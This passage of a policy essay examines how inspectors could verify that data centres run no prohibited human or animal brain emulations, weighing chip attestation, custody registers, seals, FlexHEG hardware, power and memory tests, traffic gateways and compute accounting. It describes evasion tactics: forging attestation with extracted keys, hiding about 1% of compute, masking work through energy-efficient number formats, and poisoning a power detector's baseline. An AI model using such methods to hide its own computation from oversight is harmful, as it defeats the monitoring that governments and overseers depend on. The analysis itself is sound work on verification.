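An allow-list therefore has to exclude general interpreters or include them only on strict conditions. An approved interpreter might contain its own allow-list and refuse any script whose hash was not on it. The inspector would approve the interpreter once and each script separately. The interpreter's list would also have to exclude scripts that create and run new code, or that are themselves interpreters. Otherwise the tenant could use an approved script to run unapproved code.

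This would cause a lot of trouble for lawful tenants. Web browsers, many databases and some spreadsheets can run programs their users supply. Programmers and AI agents that write software need to run code they wrote a minute ago. A host could let tenants do this on unsealed machines, or on sealed ones too small for an emulation, but a company with confidential data and a large computing job might not be able to use either.

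Software for running neural networks creates a less obvious loophole. One program can run many networks, because it loads each network's description and weights as data. If somebody expressed a human brain in that format, an approved program for running language models might run the brain as well. The inspector would have to license the network file too, or at least check that it had the structure of an ordinary AI model.

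Programs that compute on data under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) need similar treatment. If a tenant runs one inside a sealed machine, attestation can identify the program, but the checker can't read the encrypted data. This is harmless if the program only runs a fixed circuit for adding up medical statistics. But a program that accepts any circuit is an interpreter, so the allow-list would have to cover the circuits as well.

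A circuit for an encrypted processor should not be on the list without special permission, because it would hide the tenant's program from the checker as well as from the host. For now, such a circuit is far too slow to run a human emulation. The inspector would recognise a circuit for a brain emulator, but the consent check would also have to run under encryption, and somebody with the key would have to decrypt the answer before the run could begin.

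## Who vouches for the chip and the building it stands in

Remote attestation relies on a report signed by a chip that may belong to the suspect. If the suspect has tampered with the chip, the report may be false.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on a forum for Ethereum researchers, separates three claims that people often run together:

- The hardware seals the machine's memory.
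- The machine loaded particular software.
- A named operator controls the machine and protects it from tampering.

Intel and AMD designed their reports to support the claims about memory and software. They left out custody, meaning who physically controls the machine. The essay's author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, and so has an interest in people trusting TEEs. But the author is frank about the weaknesses of TEEs and says the criticisms apply to Ritual too.

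### What a chip's report leaves out

Flashbots runs sealed machines for trading on Ethereum. Its *Mind the Gap* explains that a report contains no evidence of where the processor is, so a report from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from a garage. Other evidence of location is weak. A draft published through the IETF, the internet standards body, notes that operators usually record a server's location as a label or infer it from network signals, which are easy to fake.

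In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can obtain keys that make false reports pass the usual checks.

Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside what their products are meant to stop. Intel kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after the latest findings. Intel (2025) had already declined to list earlier attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws, and advised people who rely on attestation to find out how well the machines are physically protected. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) that it planned no fixes. However, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD offered updates as an extra precaution for a different flaw that also required physical access.

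The companies' position is reasonable for their usual customers. A hospital that rents a server from Google has more to fear from hackers than from someone opening the machine, because Google's data centres have armed guards and biometric locks.

### When the suspect owns the machine

A company that rents a server normally knows who the host is, has a contract with it and can sue if something goes wrong, so it has little need for a cryptographic proof of custody.

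When an inspector is looking for a prohibited mind, the suspect may both own the servers and run the software on them. Suppose a laboratory owns a building full of sealed servers and shows the inspector a report that names a licensed emulator. The laboratory can spend as much time alone with the machines as it wants. If it has extracted a key from one of its chips, it could produce that report while running an emulator with no consent check and no limit on pain. A laboratory that rented its servers from a large cloud company would first have to get past the company's guards or corrupt its staff, so its reports would be much more convincing.

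Blockchain networks have a similar problem because they let strangers, often anonymous, run the servers. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the 2025 findings either already had other controls on who could join or added them. Secret Network, for example, admits servers hosted on Microsoft's cloud without manual approval, while other servers must be on an approved list or be voted in. A law on emulation could similarly accept reports only from licensed hosts.

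This would be awkward for an emulated person who had followed Sandberg's suggestion and bought their own hardware for protection. Inspectors would have no more reason to trust that machine's reports than the laboratory's. As a compromise, the person could keep the hardware in a licensed building whose operator could vouch for it.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Until recently, nothing in a report from one of Google's sealed Intel machines tied it to Google. The Ritual employee could run Google's published firmware (the first software a virtual machine loads) at home and get a report that looked the same.

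Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes checks that now fill much of this gap. Intel's certificates show that the processor is genuine. Google signs a list of the correct measurements for its firmware, so anyone can compare them with the measurement in the report. Google also keeps a public register of its Intel hosts, which inspectors can use to check custody. They look up the processor's identification number, found in the certificate that comes with the report, to get the machine's region and the time when Google last issued its attestation certificates.

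Google also puts a hash of the virtual machine's project number, zone and instance number into the report that the Intel processor signs. This stops a tenant from presenting a report from another virtual machine. But the hypervisor supplies the hash, so it means little unless the processor is also listed in Google's register.

Flashbots has added the register to its checking software, though it would prefer a method that any host could use. Google's guide describes the register entry as a file to download and does not mention a signature. An inspector could therefore check custody now but might have trouble proving to a court later what the entry had contained.

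The software evidence is also incomplete. Google publishes the compiled firmware but not its source code, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Google also doesn't sign reference values for the hardware description that the host gives a virtual machine at start-up. Auditors of WhatsApp's system found that a false description could expose protected memory.

Microsoft Azure puts its own program, called a paravisor, inside the sealed machine, underneath the tenant's operating system. On Intel machines, the processor's launch measurement covers the paravisor rather than the tenant's software. To measure the tenant's system, the paravisor runs a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records what a computer loads when it starts. Microsoft certifies the virtual TPM's signing key, in effect vouching that the machine is in Azure. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code, but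 outsiders can't confirm that a running copy was built from it.

Amazon's Nitro is the simplest to check. It produces one document, signed with a key that Amazon certifies, which contains the software's measurements and shows that the machine belongs to Amazon. But Nitro isolates the tenant's software with Amazon's own system instead of the memory protection that Intel and AMD build into their processors, so no separate chip maker confirms that the memory is sealed.

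| | Google Cloud (Intel machines) | Microsoft Azure | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs for sealed memory | Intel | Intel or AMD | Amazon |
| Who signs for the software | Intel for the measurements; Google for the expected firmware values | The chip maker for the paravisor; Microsoft's virtual TPM for the tenant's system | Amazon |
| Who vouches for custody | Google, through a public register | Microsoft, by certifying the virtual TPM's key | Amazon, in the same document |
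| What an outsider can check | Intel's signature, the firmware values and the register entry | Both chains of signatures | Amazon's signature and the measurements |
| What an outsider cannot check | How Google built the firmware | Whether the paravisor matches its published code | Anything independently of Amazon |

Google and Microsoft also run services that check the evidence and issue a verdict. Google Cloud offers its service for both Intel and AMD machines. These services save work, but an inspector who relies on one trusts the cloud company to check the chip maker's signature properly.

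A custody statement from any of the three companies shows whose machine it is but not whether anyone has opened it. The inspector has to judge the chance of tampering from the company's reputation and its guards. This seems good enough for most crimes by tenants, because a cloud company that protected a criminal customer would be putting a very large business at risk, but it doesn't help when the company itself is the suspect.

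### Endorsements from the owner

Intel has designed a Platform Ownership Endorsement for any host that uses its processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The owner or someone acting for it, rather than Intel, signs the statement.

Flashbots explains how it would work in a large data centre:

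1. The host makes an inventory of the permanent identification numbers of the processors it buys.
2. When a server first starts, it generates a second number, which identifies the whole machine and which the host can reset.
3. Intel signs a document linking the machine's number to its processors, so the host can confirm that they are in its inventory.
4. The host signs an endorsement containing the machine's number and the owner's name.
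5. An inspector compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence.

If the host sells the server, it should reset the machine's number so that the old endorsement no longer matches, because there is no built-in way to cancel an endorsement. Intel's software makes endorsements last five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. If a host sold a server after one year without resetting it, the buyer could move it to a basement and keep using the old host's endorsement for another four years.

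The endorsement is also only as trustworthy as whoever signed it. The laboratory in the earlier example could truthfully sign a statement that it owned its servers, but this would only confirm that the suspect had physical control of them. So an inspector would have to decide in advance whose signatures to accept. Even a signature the inspector accepted wouldn't cover the GPUs, where most of an emulation would probably run, because the number identifies an Intel machine and not the other companies' chips attached to it.

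Intel's first tool for the scheme, which Benny_Intel announced in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, could only extract the identification numbers. By July 2026 Intel's free tools could also create, sign and check endorsements. Bronk and colleagues list no working versions by anyone else. AMD has not announced an equivalent. Smaller hosts such as OVH and OpenMetal might gain the most, because they rent out whole servers with Intel's protection but have had no standard way to show that a report came from their buildings.

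### Registers, visits and seals

The Proof of Cloud alliance, a group of blockchain companies, is trying to establish custody without relying on the owner's word. It keeps a register that links each chip's identification number to the building where the chip is located. zkVerify (2025), a member, says that several members check and sign each entry, so none can change the register alone. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* describes visits in which members confirm that a machine is in a professional data centre with biometric locks and guards.

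This is closer to what an inspector of minds would need, because the witnesses don't work for the host. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that somebody has to verify every processor individually, which would be slow for a large data centre. When that essay was written, the public also couldn't search the register. The members all want blockchain customers to trust TEEs, so a government would probably want its own witnesses.

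The alliance plans to add a technical check, which Flashbots helped to develop, to catch a host that runs a sealed machine at home but forwards some of the inspector's questions to a genuine cloud server. The sealed machine's report would contain a hash of the signing key in the server's TPM, and the TPM would use that key only if the server had started with approved software. The inspector would request fresh signatures from both the sealed machine and the TPM and compare their measurements. A mismatch would show that the signatures came from different machines. Flashbots has a prototype on Google Cloud, but many hosts don't give tenants the TPM access it needs. The check also relies on the cloud company to guard the building.

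A visit shows only that a machine was in the right place and apparently intact that day. To cover the time between visits, inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on the servers, as nuclear inspectors do on containers and equipment. They would record each seal's number and appearance, then check on the next visit that nobody had broken or replaced it. They could also use cameras to monitor the racks.

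Seals would be a nuisance in a working data centre, where parts often fail. A host would have to wait for an inspector before each repair or break the seal and explain it later. A dishonest host could claim that it broke the seal to replace a faulty fan. The safest rule would be to stop accepting reports from any machine with a broken seal until somebody had examined it and given it new keys, since the host could keep using a stolen key to produce false reports long after closing the case.

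The inspectors should also attach the seals before any emulation starts, because switching off a sealed virtual machine later could destroy the person inside.

### The chip maker's keys

Guards and seals don't protect against the chip maker. Every signature in an Intel report leads back to a key that Intel controls, and the same is true of AMD and NVIDIA. Gloria Z points out that whoever controls such a key could approve a signing key that isn't in any chip and use it to sign a report for any software. There is no evidence that a chip maker has done this, but an inspector who saw only the report couldn't detect it.

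The chip maker can also invalidate a machine's reports by revoking its certificate. In November 2025, after researchers used a genuine Intel key to generate false reports, Intel added the key to its list of revoked certificates. Anyone using an old copy of the list would still have accepted the false reports. That revocation was sensible, but a government could order a company to revoke the certificates of a foreign rival's honest machines.

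The Ritual employee worries about another kind of secret order, the national security letter. American agencies use these letters to demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer, and they issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The employee suggests that a government could read a sealed machine by combining data from a cloud company with secrets that chip makers probably keep for each processor, but admits that this is speculative. National security letters cover only certain customer records, so a government would need some other legal power to do this. Intel also states that its basic memory key combines a secret built into the chip with a value that changes at every restart, so a copy of the built-in secret would not be enough to work out the key.

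A foreign state might still refuse to take the risk. Suppose China accused an American company of running stolen emulations of Chinese citizens. The company could offer an attestation based on keys from Intel and NVIDIA, with Google vouching for the building. All three are American companies subject to American orders, so Chinese officials would have little reason to trust the attestation. Americans would have the same doubts about a Chinese data centre full of Chinese chips. Gloria Z thinks a treaty that relied only on chip makers from one country would probably be unacceptable.

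One remedy is to require signatures from chips made in two rival countries. Apple already has a two-vendor rule for its service on Google Cloud, though the vendors there are all American. A Chinese security chip in an American server could record which software the server loaded at startup. But it could not inspect the inside of the American processor, so anyone relying on the record would have to assume that the processor was running that software correctly.

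For ordinary software, several countries could run the same program on their own machines and compare the results, and a single machine that hadn't been tampered with would expose a false answer. With an emulation, every extra run would create another copy of the person, which the law might forbid. Each copy would also give thieves another place to steal the person from.

### Open chip designs

Publishing the chip's design would let rival states examine it for themselves. OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip that can act as a root of trust, and Caliptra is an open design that companies can build into larger processors. Gloria Z notes that some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain open designs. Competitors and even hostile governments often share open security technology because each can look for faults in it.

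These designs cover only a small part of a server. An open security chip could measure and sign the first software that loads, but the processor and GPUs running the emulation would still have secret designs. A flaw or back door in any of them could expose the emulation even if the security chip worked correctly.

A published design also doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Chips have no equivalent of software's reproducible builds. Inspectors could choose chips at random and have a laboratory take them apart, but that destroys the chips examined and leaves some doubt about the ones installed.

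The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort described in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, is working on ways to inspect chips without destroying them. It also wants to replace stored keys with keys that a chip regenerates from tiny variations in its own silicon. Probing the chip would tend to destroy those variations. The maker would then not need to put a key into the chip or keep a copy. Somebody would still have to record which keys belonged to genuine chips, and rival states could send witnesses to the factory. The work on the signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and a complete processor of this kind is still at the feasibility stage.

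## Proving that a whole data centre runs nothing else

Even an accurate report from an untampered chip covers only one sealed virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start another on the same hardware, with different software and no monitoring. The hardware isolates the two machines, so neither can inspect the other. A laboratory could therefore answer every question about its licensed emulator truthfully while torturing someone in a second machine that inspectors did not know about.

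To prove that a data centre runs nothing else, an inspector needs evidence about everything it has computed. The closest existing plans come from research on international AI agreements, in which countries might promise not to train AI models above a certain size and would want to check on each other without disclosing their own models. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort should make it possible. One of their schemes would put special verification hardware in data centres and send sensitive checks to a separate data centre that all sides had verified. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proving a negative among the main difficulties.

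### Accurate, compliant and complete

In most of these plans, the host declares what its chips have done. Gloria Z separates three things an inspector must then establish: that the declaration is accurate, that the work it describes complies with the rules, and that the declaration is complete.

Suppose a host declares that 600 GPUs ran Maria's emulation from Monday to Friday. The inspector can check accuracy by confirming that those GPUs ran that emulator on that scan, and compliance by looking at the emulator's licence and Maria's consent. The declaration can pass both checks even if it omits what the GPUs did at the weekend, or another hundred GPUs in the same data centre.

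Attestation helps mainly with accuracy and compliance, and less with completeness, which Gloria Z counts among the problems that have no settled design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides completeness into two tasks, accounting for all the work in known data centres and making sure there are no hidden ones.

AI agreements can tolerate some gaps in verification, because someone who can hide only a little computing can't train a very large model with it. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and deliberately exclude smaller ones. But a law against prohibited minds has much less room for error, because a mind that is tortured suffers from the first second.

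### What one per cent could hide

Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each do 10^15 operations a second. If the host hides 1% of this capacity, it has 10^17 hidden operations a second. The stricter training threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, is 10^24 operations in total. The hidden share would reach that in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

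An unencrypted human emulation that needs 10^18 operations a second would run there at a tenth of normal speed, so it would live through about 12 days over the same 116 days.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for the host than computation. If the host used 1% of the data centre's 10,000 H100s, those 100 chips would hold only 8 terabytes, while an emulation that stores one byte per synapse needs about 100 terabytes. It might do better to use all 10,000 chips for 1% of the time, along with 10 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on each. It would then have to hide an eighth of the memory as well as 1% of the calculations.

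Animal emulations would be much easier to hide. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so by the same estimates 100 H100s could hold about 80 mouse emulations and run them all at full speed.

### Making every chip report

The simplest remedy is to demand attestation from every chip. Gloria Z suggests that this might account for everything running within one building, because every GPU would have to show that it was running approved software. But each attestation report covers only the moment it was made, and the host could attach a GPU to a licensed machine for the inspection, then move it to another afterwards.

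An inspector could require the host to use an approved hypervisor that starts only listed virtual machines and logs each one. The inspector would then learn which approved software each customer used and when. Today's GPUs offer little help in checking that nothing else runs. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use, and that someone who controls the host can reset or forge its counters.

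*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything that goes in or out. This processor is tied to the AI chip rather than to a virtual machine, so work from an undeclared virtual machine would have to pass through it too. It could sign a record of the chip's work, and guarantee processors could combine their records to cover a job spread over thousands of chips.

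The guarantee processor could also block work that breaks the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists control over the chip's use, accurate timekeeping and rule updates by authorised parties among its design goals. A rule for minds might let the chip run an emulator only with a signed authorisation for the scan. Since no program can recognise every disguised emulator, the rule would probably have to be an allow-list.

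Having the processor enforce the rules could reveal very little about lawful customers, because it might report only that their work had complied. But it would give a lot of power to whoever wrote the rules. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Mistakes would be more serious with emulated people, since a clerical error over a licence could stop someone's mind. The processor should at least save the person's state before stopping them.

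FlexHEG is still a design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. The 2025 papers aimed for deployment by 2027.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

None of this covers chips that inspectors don't know about. Because few companies make chips, Scher and Thiergart would track them from the factory onwards, which they think is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared building and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, though it takes a lot of staff and leaves gaps between visits.

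A chip could also help prove its location by replying to servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a very quick reply to a server in Frankfurt shows that the chip is fairly near Frankfurt. This fails if someone has extracted the chip's key and put it in another device.

Inspectors can learn from a register how many chips a company has and where they are, but almost nothing about the company's customers. A register of AI chips could also miss an emulation that ran on ordinary processors or on chips designed to imitate neurons, so a law about minds would need a register that covers those too.

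Hidden sites still need electricity, and Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated whether American power companies could find them. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, it would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, about as much as 20 homes. Most businesses use far less power at night than during the day. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a load as steady as an AI cluster's.

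Power companies have already found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from about 9,000 devices on its network to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A cluster inside a factory that already uses five times as much power is much harder to detect, so inspectors would have to visit likely sites in person. Parshall finds that in many scenarios the number of visits would be similar to the roughly 30,000 inspections that OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, makes each year. The study leaves out sites that generate their own power. Detailed meter readings would also raise privacy concerns for every other business.

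A hidden human emulation would be easier to detect than a cluster of 16 H100s. It would need about 550 of NVIDIA's B200s for memory alone, and by Parshall's figures those would draw about 1.2 megawatts with cooling, as much as a thousand homes. The host might try to divide it among small sites, as companies can do with AI training, but this would be difficult because parts of a brain exchange signals constantly. Running the emulation slowly would make it easier. At a tenth of normal speed, each one-millisecond step would last 10 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to cross 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would have enough memory to emulate a dozen mice.

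### Testing what is in the memory

Monfared and colleagues tested a way to check a GPU's memory without trusting the GPU or its owner. The inspector fills most of the memory with random data, which nobody can compress. At unpredictable moments, the inspector sends a random number that the GPU has to use in a long calculation on the stored data. If the host has moved the data out to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection and answers late.

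With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the late answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer, so they were easy to recognise. A delay also appeared when the researchers loaded a language model too large to fit beside the data. Occasional tests hardly slowed the GPU's other work and reveal almost nothing about the customer. But the researchers did not measure error rates, and they stress that the method does not cryptographically prove what a GPU is doing.

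The test seems well suited to emulations because they need so much memory. But lawful customers need memory too, and 60 gigabytes is three-quarters of an H100's memory. Gloria Z suggests testing for data that the customer has declared, such as a language model's weights. Random data would then have to fill only the remaining space.

An emulation that took 10 gigabytes from each of 10,000 chips would be harder to catch than the one large model in the experiment. The delay is roughly proportional to the amount of missing data, so a delay of 350 milliseconds would shrink to about 60, which ordinary network delays might hide.

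### Measuring the power

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that comparing a machine's electricity use with its declared work is a poor way to detect undeclared work. Every calculation uses energy, but the energy for one operation on an A100 varied about 25-fold, mostly because of the number format. The numbers themselves also mattered, because multiplying zeros takes less energy.

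A dishonest host can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy it saves for something else. In an experiment, the researchers hid work equal to as much as 41% of the machine's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. They calculated that they could not rule out 116% in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format.

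Adding several favourable assumptions lowers the limit to 5.9%. The inspector would have to re-run the declared work and know the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet measure reliably from outside. Even then, the host in Gloria Z's example could hide almost six times its 1%.

The way power changes over time is more informative. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same researchers looked for the rhythm of AI training, which alternates between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. On simulated data, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. But an emulation running at a tenth of normal speed would take 100 steps a second, and the simulated meter took only 20 readings a second, too few to resolve those steps.

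*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that can be trained without examples of prohibited work, which is helpful because nobody has a human emulation to measure. A sensor on the GPU's power cable first records the current during permitted work, and software then flags anything that looks different. On a single H200, the detector caught all 188 episodes in which hidden AI training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

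At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Even a genuine alarm would show only that the work was undeclared, and a harmless maintenance program could trigger one.

A dishonest host could do more damage by corrupting the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm's threshold. The detector then missed one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and occasionally test the detector with hidden work of their own. They would also need to know whether it could catch very small amounts of hidden work, because when Kimpson ran training alongside permitted work, training had a target share of at least a quarter of the GPU.

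Power readings may reveal something about lawful customers. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out the design of an AI model from a GPU's magnetic field.

### Recording the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the data that passes through and gives the inspector only the hashes. The inspector can later choose some at random, and the host has to send the matching data to a secure facility that checks it against the declared work. The gateway also rewrites message headers and changes the timing of messages, so that the host can't hide information in either. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway but think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

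The gateway stops the results of hidden work from being exported, but does not directly stop the work itself. This would hamper a business that sold the labour of kidnapped emulations, because the work would have to leave the building, but not a sadist who worked there. The gateway would at least record a 100-terabyte brain scan coming in, unless somebody carried the scan in on disks.

The design is awkward for privacy because the host has to keep all the traffic for as long as it might need to prove its innocence. WhatsApp's private AI service, by contrast, protects its users partly by keeping nothing between requests. A host could store encrypted traffic, but somebody would also have to store the keys.

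### Re-running the declared work

Random checks are a good way to find false declarations. If 0.1% of a host's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. But they can't directly find work that has no record.

They can help indirectly through compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart describe. The host records what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the inspector can confirm that the declared jobs used 237,600 of them, 1% is unexplained.

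Real jobs are less predictable. A host could finish a declared job in nine hours and claim that it took ten. To detect this, an inspector would need to estimate how efficiently the cluster should run the job, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. An estimate accurate to within about 10% would expose the false claim, but catching a host that exaggerated every job by only 1% would require accuracy to within about 1%.

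*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to re-run AI work in small blocks. The company records the state at the start and end of each block. The customer repeats the calculation inside a TEE, which keeps the company's model private, and checks that the results match, apart from rounding errors. According to Gloria Z, researchers have tried TEE-based checks with a small model but not yet with the largest ones.

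If an inspector re-ran an hour of computation in which an emulated person was tortured, that person would be tortured again. Re-running only short blocks might avoid this, since a few milliseconds of one brain region is probably too little for anyone to experience anything.

| Remedy | What it could show | What it reveals about lawful customers | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation from every chip | Which software each chip is running when asked | Which approved software they use | Works for individual machines |
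| FlexHEG | All work on a chip; it could also block unlicensed work | Possibly only that they followed the rules | Design |
| Chip register and visits | How many chips a host has and where | Almost nothing | Possible now |
| Memory tests | Whether declared data is still in memory | Almost nothing | Tested on an H100 |
| Power metering | Whether the work differs from the declaration | Possibly the design of their AI models | Tested on single GPUs; simulated for a data centre |
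| Network gateway | Whether undeclared data enters or leaves | Little to the inspector, but the host must store their traffic | Design |
| Random re-running | Whether the declared work took place | Little, if a sealed machine does it | Tested with a small model |

Combining several remedies would make cheating harder, because the host would have to fake consistent evidence for all of them. But nobody has shown that any combination can detect a hidden 1% of the workload across a whole data centre.

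*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, has a stricter fallback. If the available methods can't give enough assurance, the host must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. A confirmed shutdown would be convincing evidence that nothing was running, but a host with lawful emulated residents in its data centre could hardly agree to it.

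Baker and colleagues also recommend staff interviews and whistleblower protection programmes, which need little new technology. These work best when many people know the secret, but one dishonest administrator might be enough to hide 1% of a data centre.

### When a host refuses

Most of these remedies need the host's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the rules. An agreement can also make the refusal itself a violation.

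A host's refusal to attest is stronger evidence of a prohibited mind when fewer lawful hosts refuse. Suppose that a country has 10,000 hosts, and one of them runs a prohibited mind and refuses to attest. If the country doesn't require attestation, perhaps 90% of the lawful hosts don't attest either, and the chance that a particular host that refuses is running a prohibited mind is about 1 in 9,000. If only 1% of lawful hosts refused, the chance would be about 1 in 100, which might justify a search but not a conviction, and if only one lawful host refused, it would be 1 in 2.

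Lawful hosts may have good reasons to refuse. Their chips may be too old, or they may do secret work for the armed forces. A Chinese host may not trust a report that depends on American keys. Harack and colleagues regard the conflict between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some agreements. Governments would have to address these objections before they could fairly treat a refusal as suspicious.

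A country that requires attestation can punish refusal directly, much as Britain punishes people who withhold encryption keys. If the host is outside such a country, other governments need influence over it, perhaps through its supply of chips or its access to customers.

Governments that control the chip supply could allow sales only to hosts that agree to attest. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that the United States was restricting exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. They suggest that checking how buyers use the chips could replace some of these restrictions, which would give foreign hosts a commercial reason to cooperate. To keep influence over hosts after the sale, the maker could build chips that stop working unless the host regularly renews a licence.

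This would work only if every major chip maker took part. China has its own AI chip industry, so a host that could buy Chinese chips might not care about losing American ones. The rule would also come too late for chips that hosts already own.

Governments could put pressure on hosts that need foreign customers by controlling network access. WhatsApp already won't send messages to a server that can't produce valid attestation evidence. Governments could require banks and employers to apply the same rule, or order internet providers to block hosts that won't attest. They could also forbid their residents to send brain scans to such hosts, though people who steal scans would ignore the ban.

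These measures would hurt a company that sold the work of kidnapped emulations, but they would do little to stop a secret police force from interrogating a thousand copies of a dissident. If its government had its own chips and needed no foreign customers, other countries would have to rely on defectors and spies. Harack and colleagues think that countries can learn broad facts about one another's computing this way, such as how much hardware and power they have, but can't reliably find out in detail what the computers are doing.
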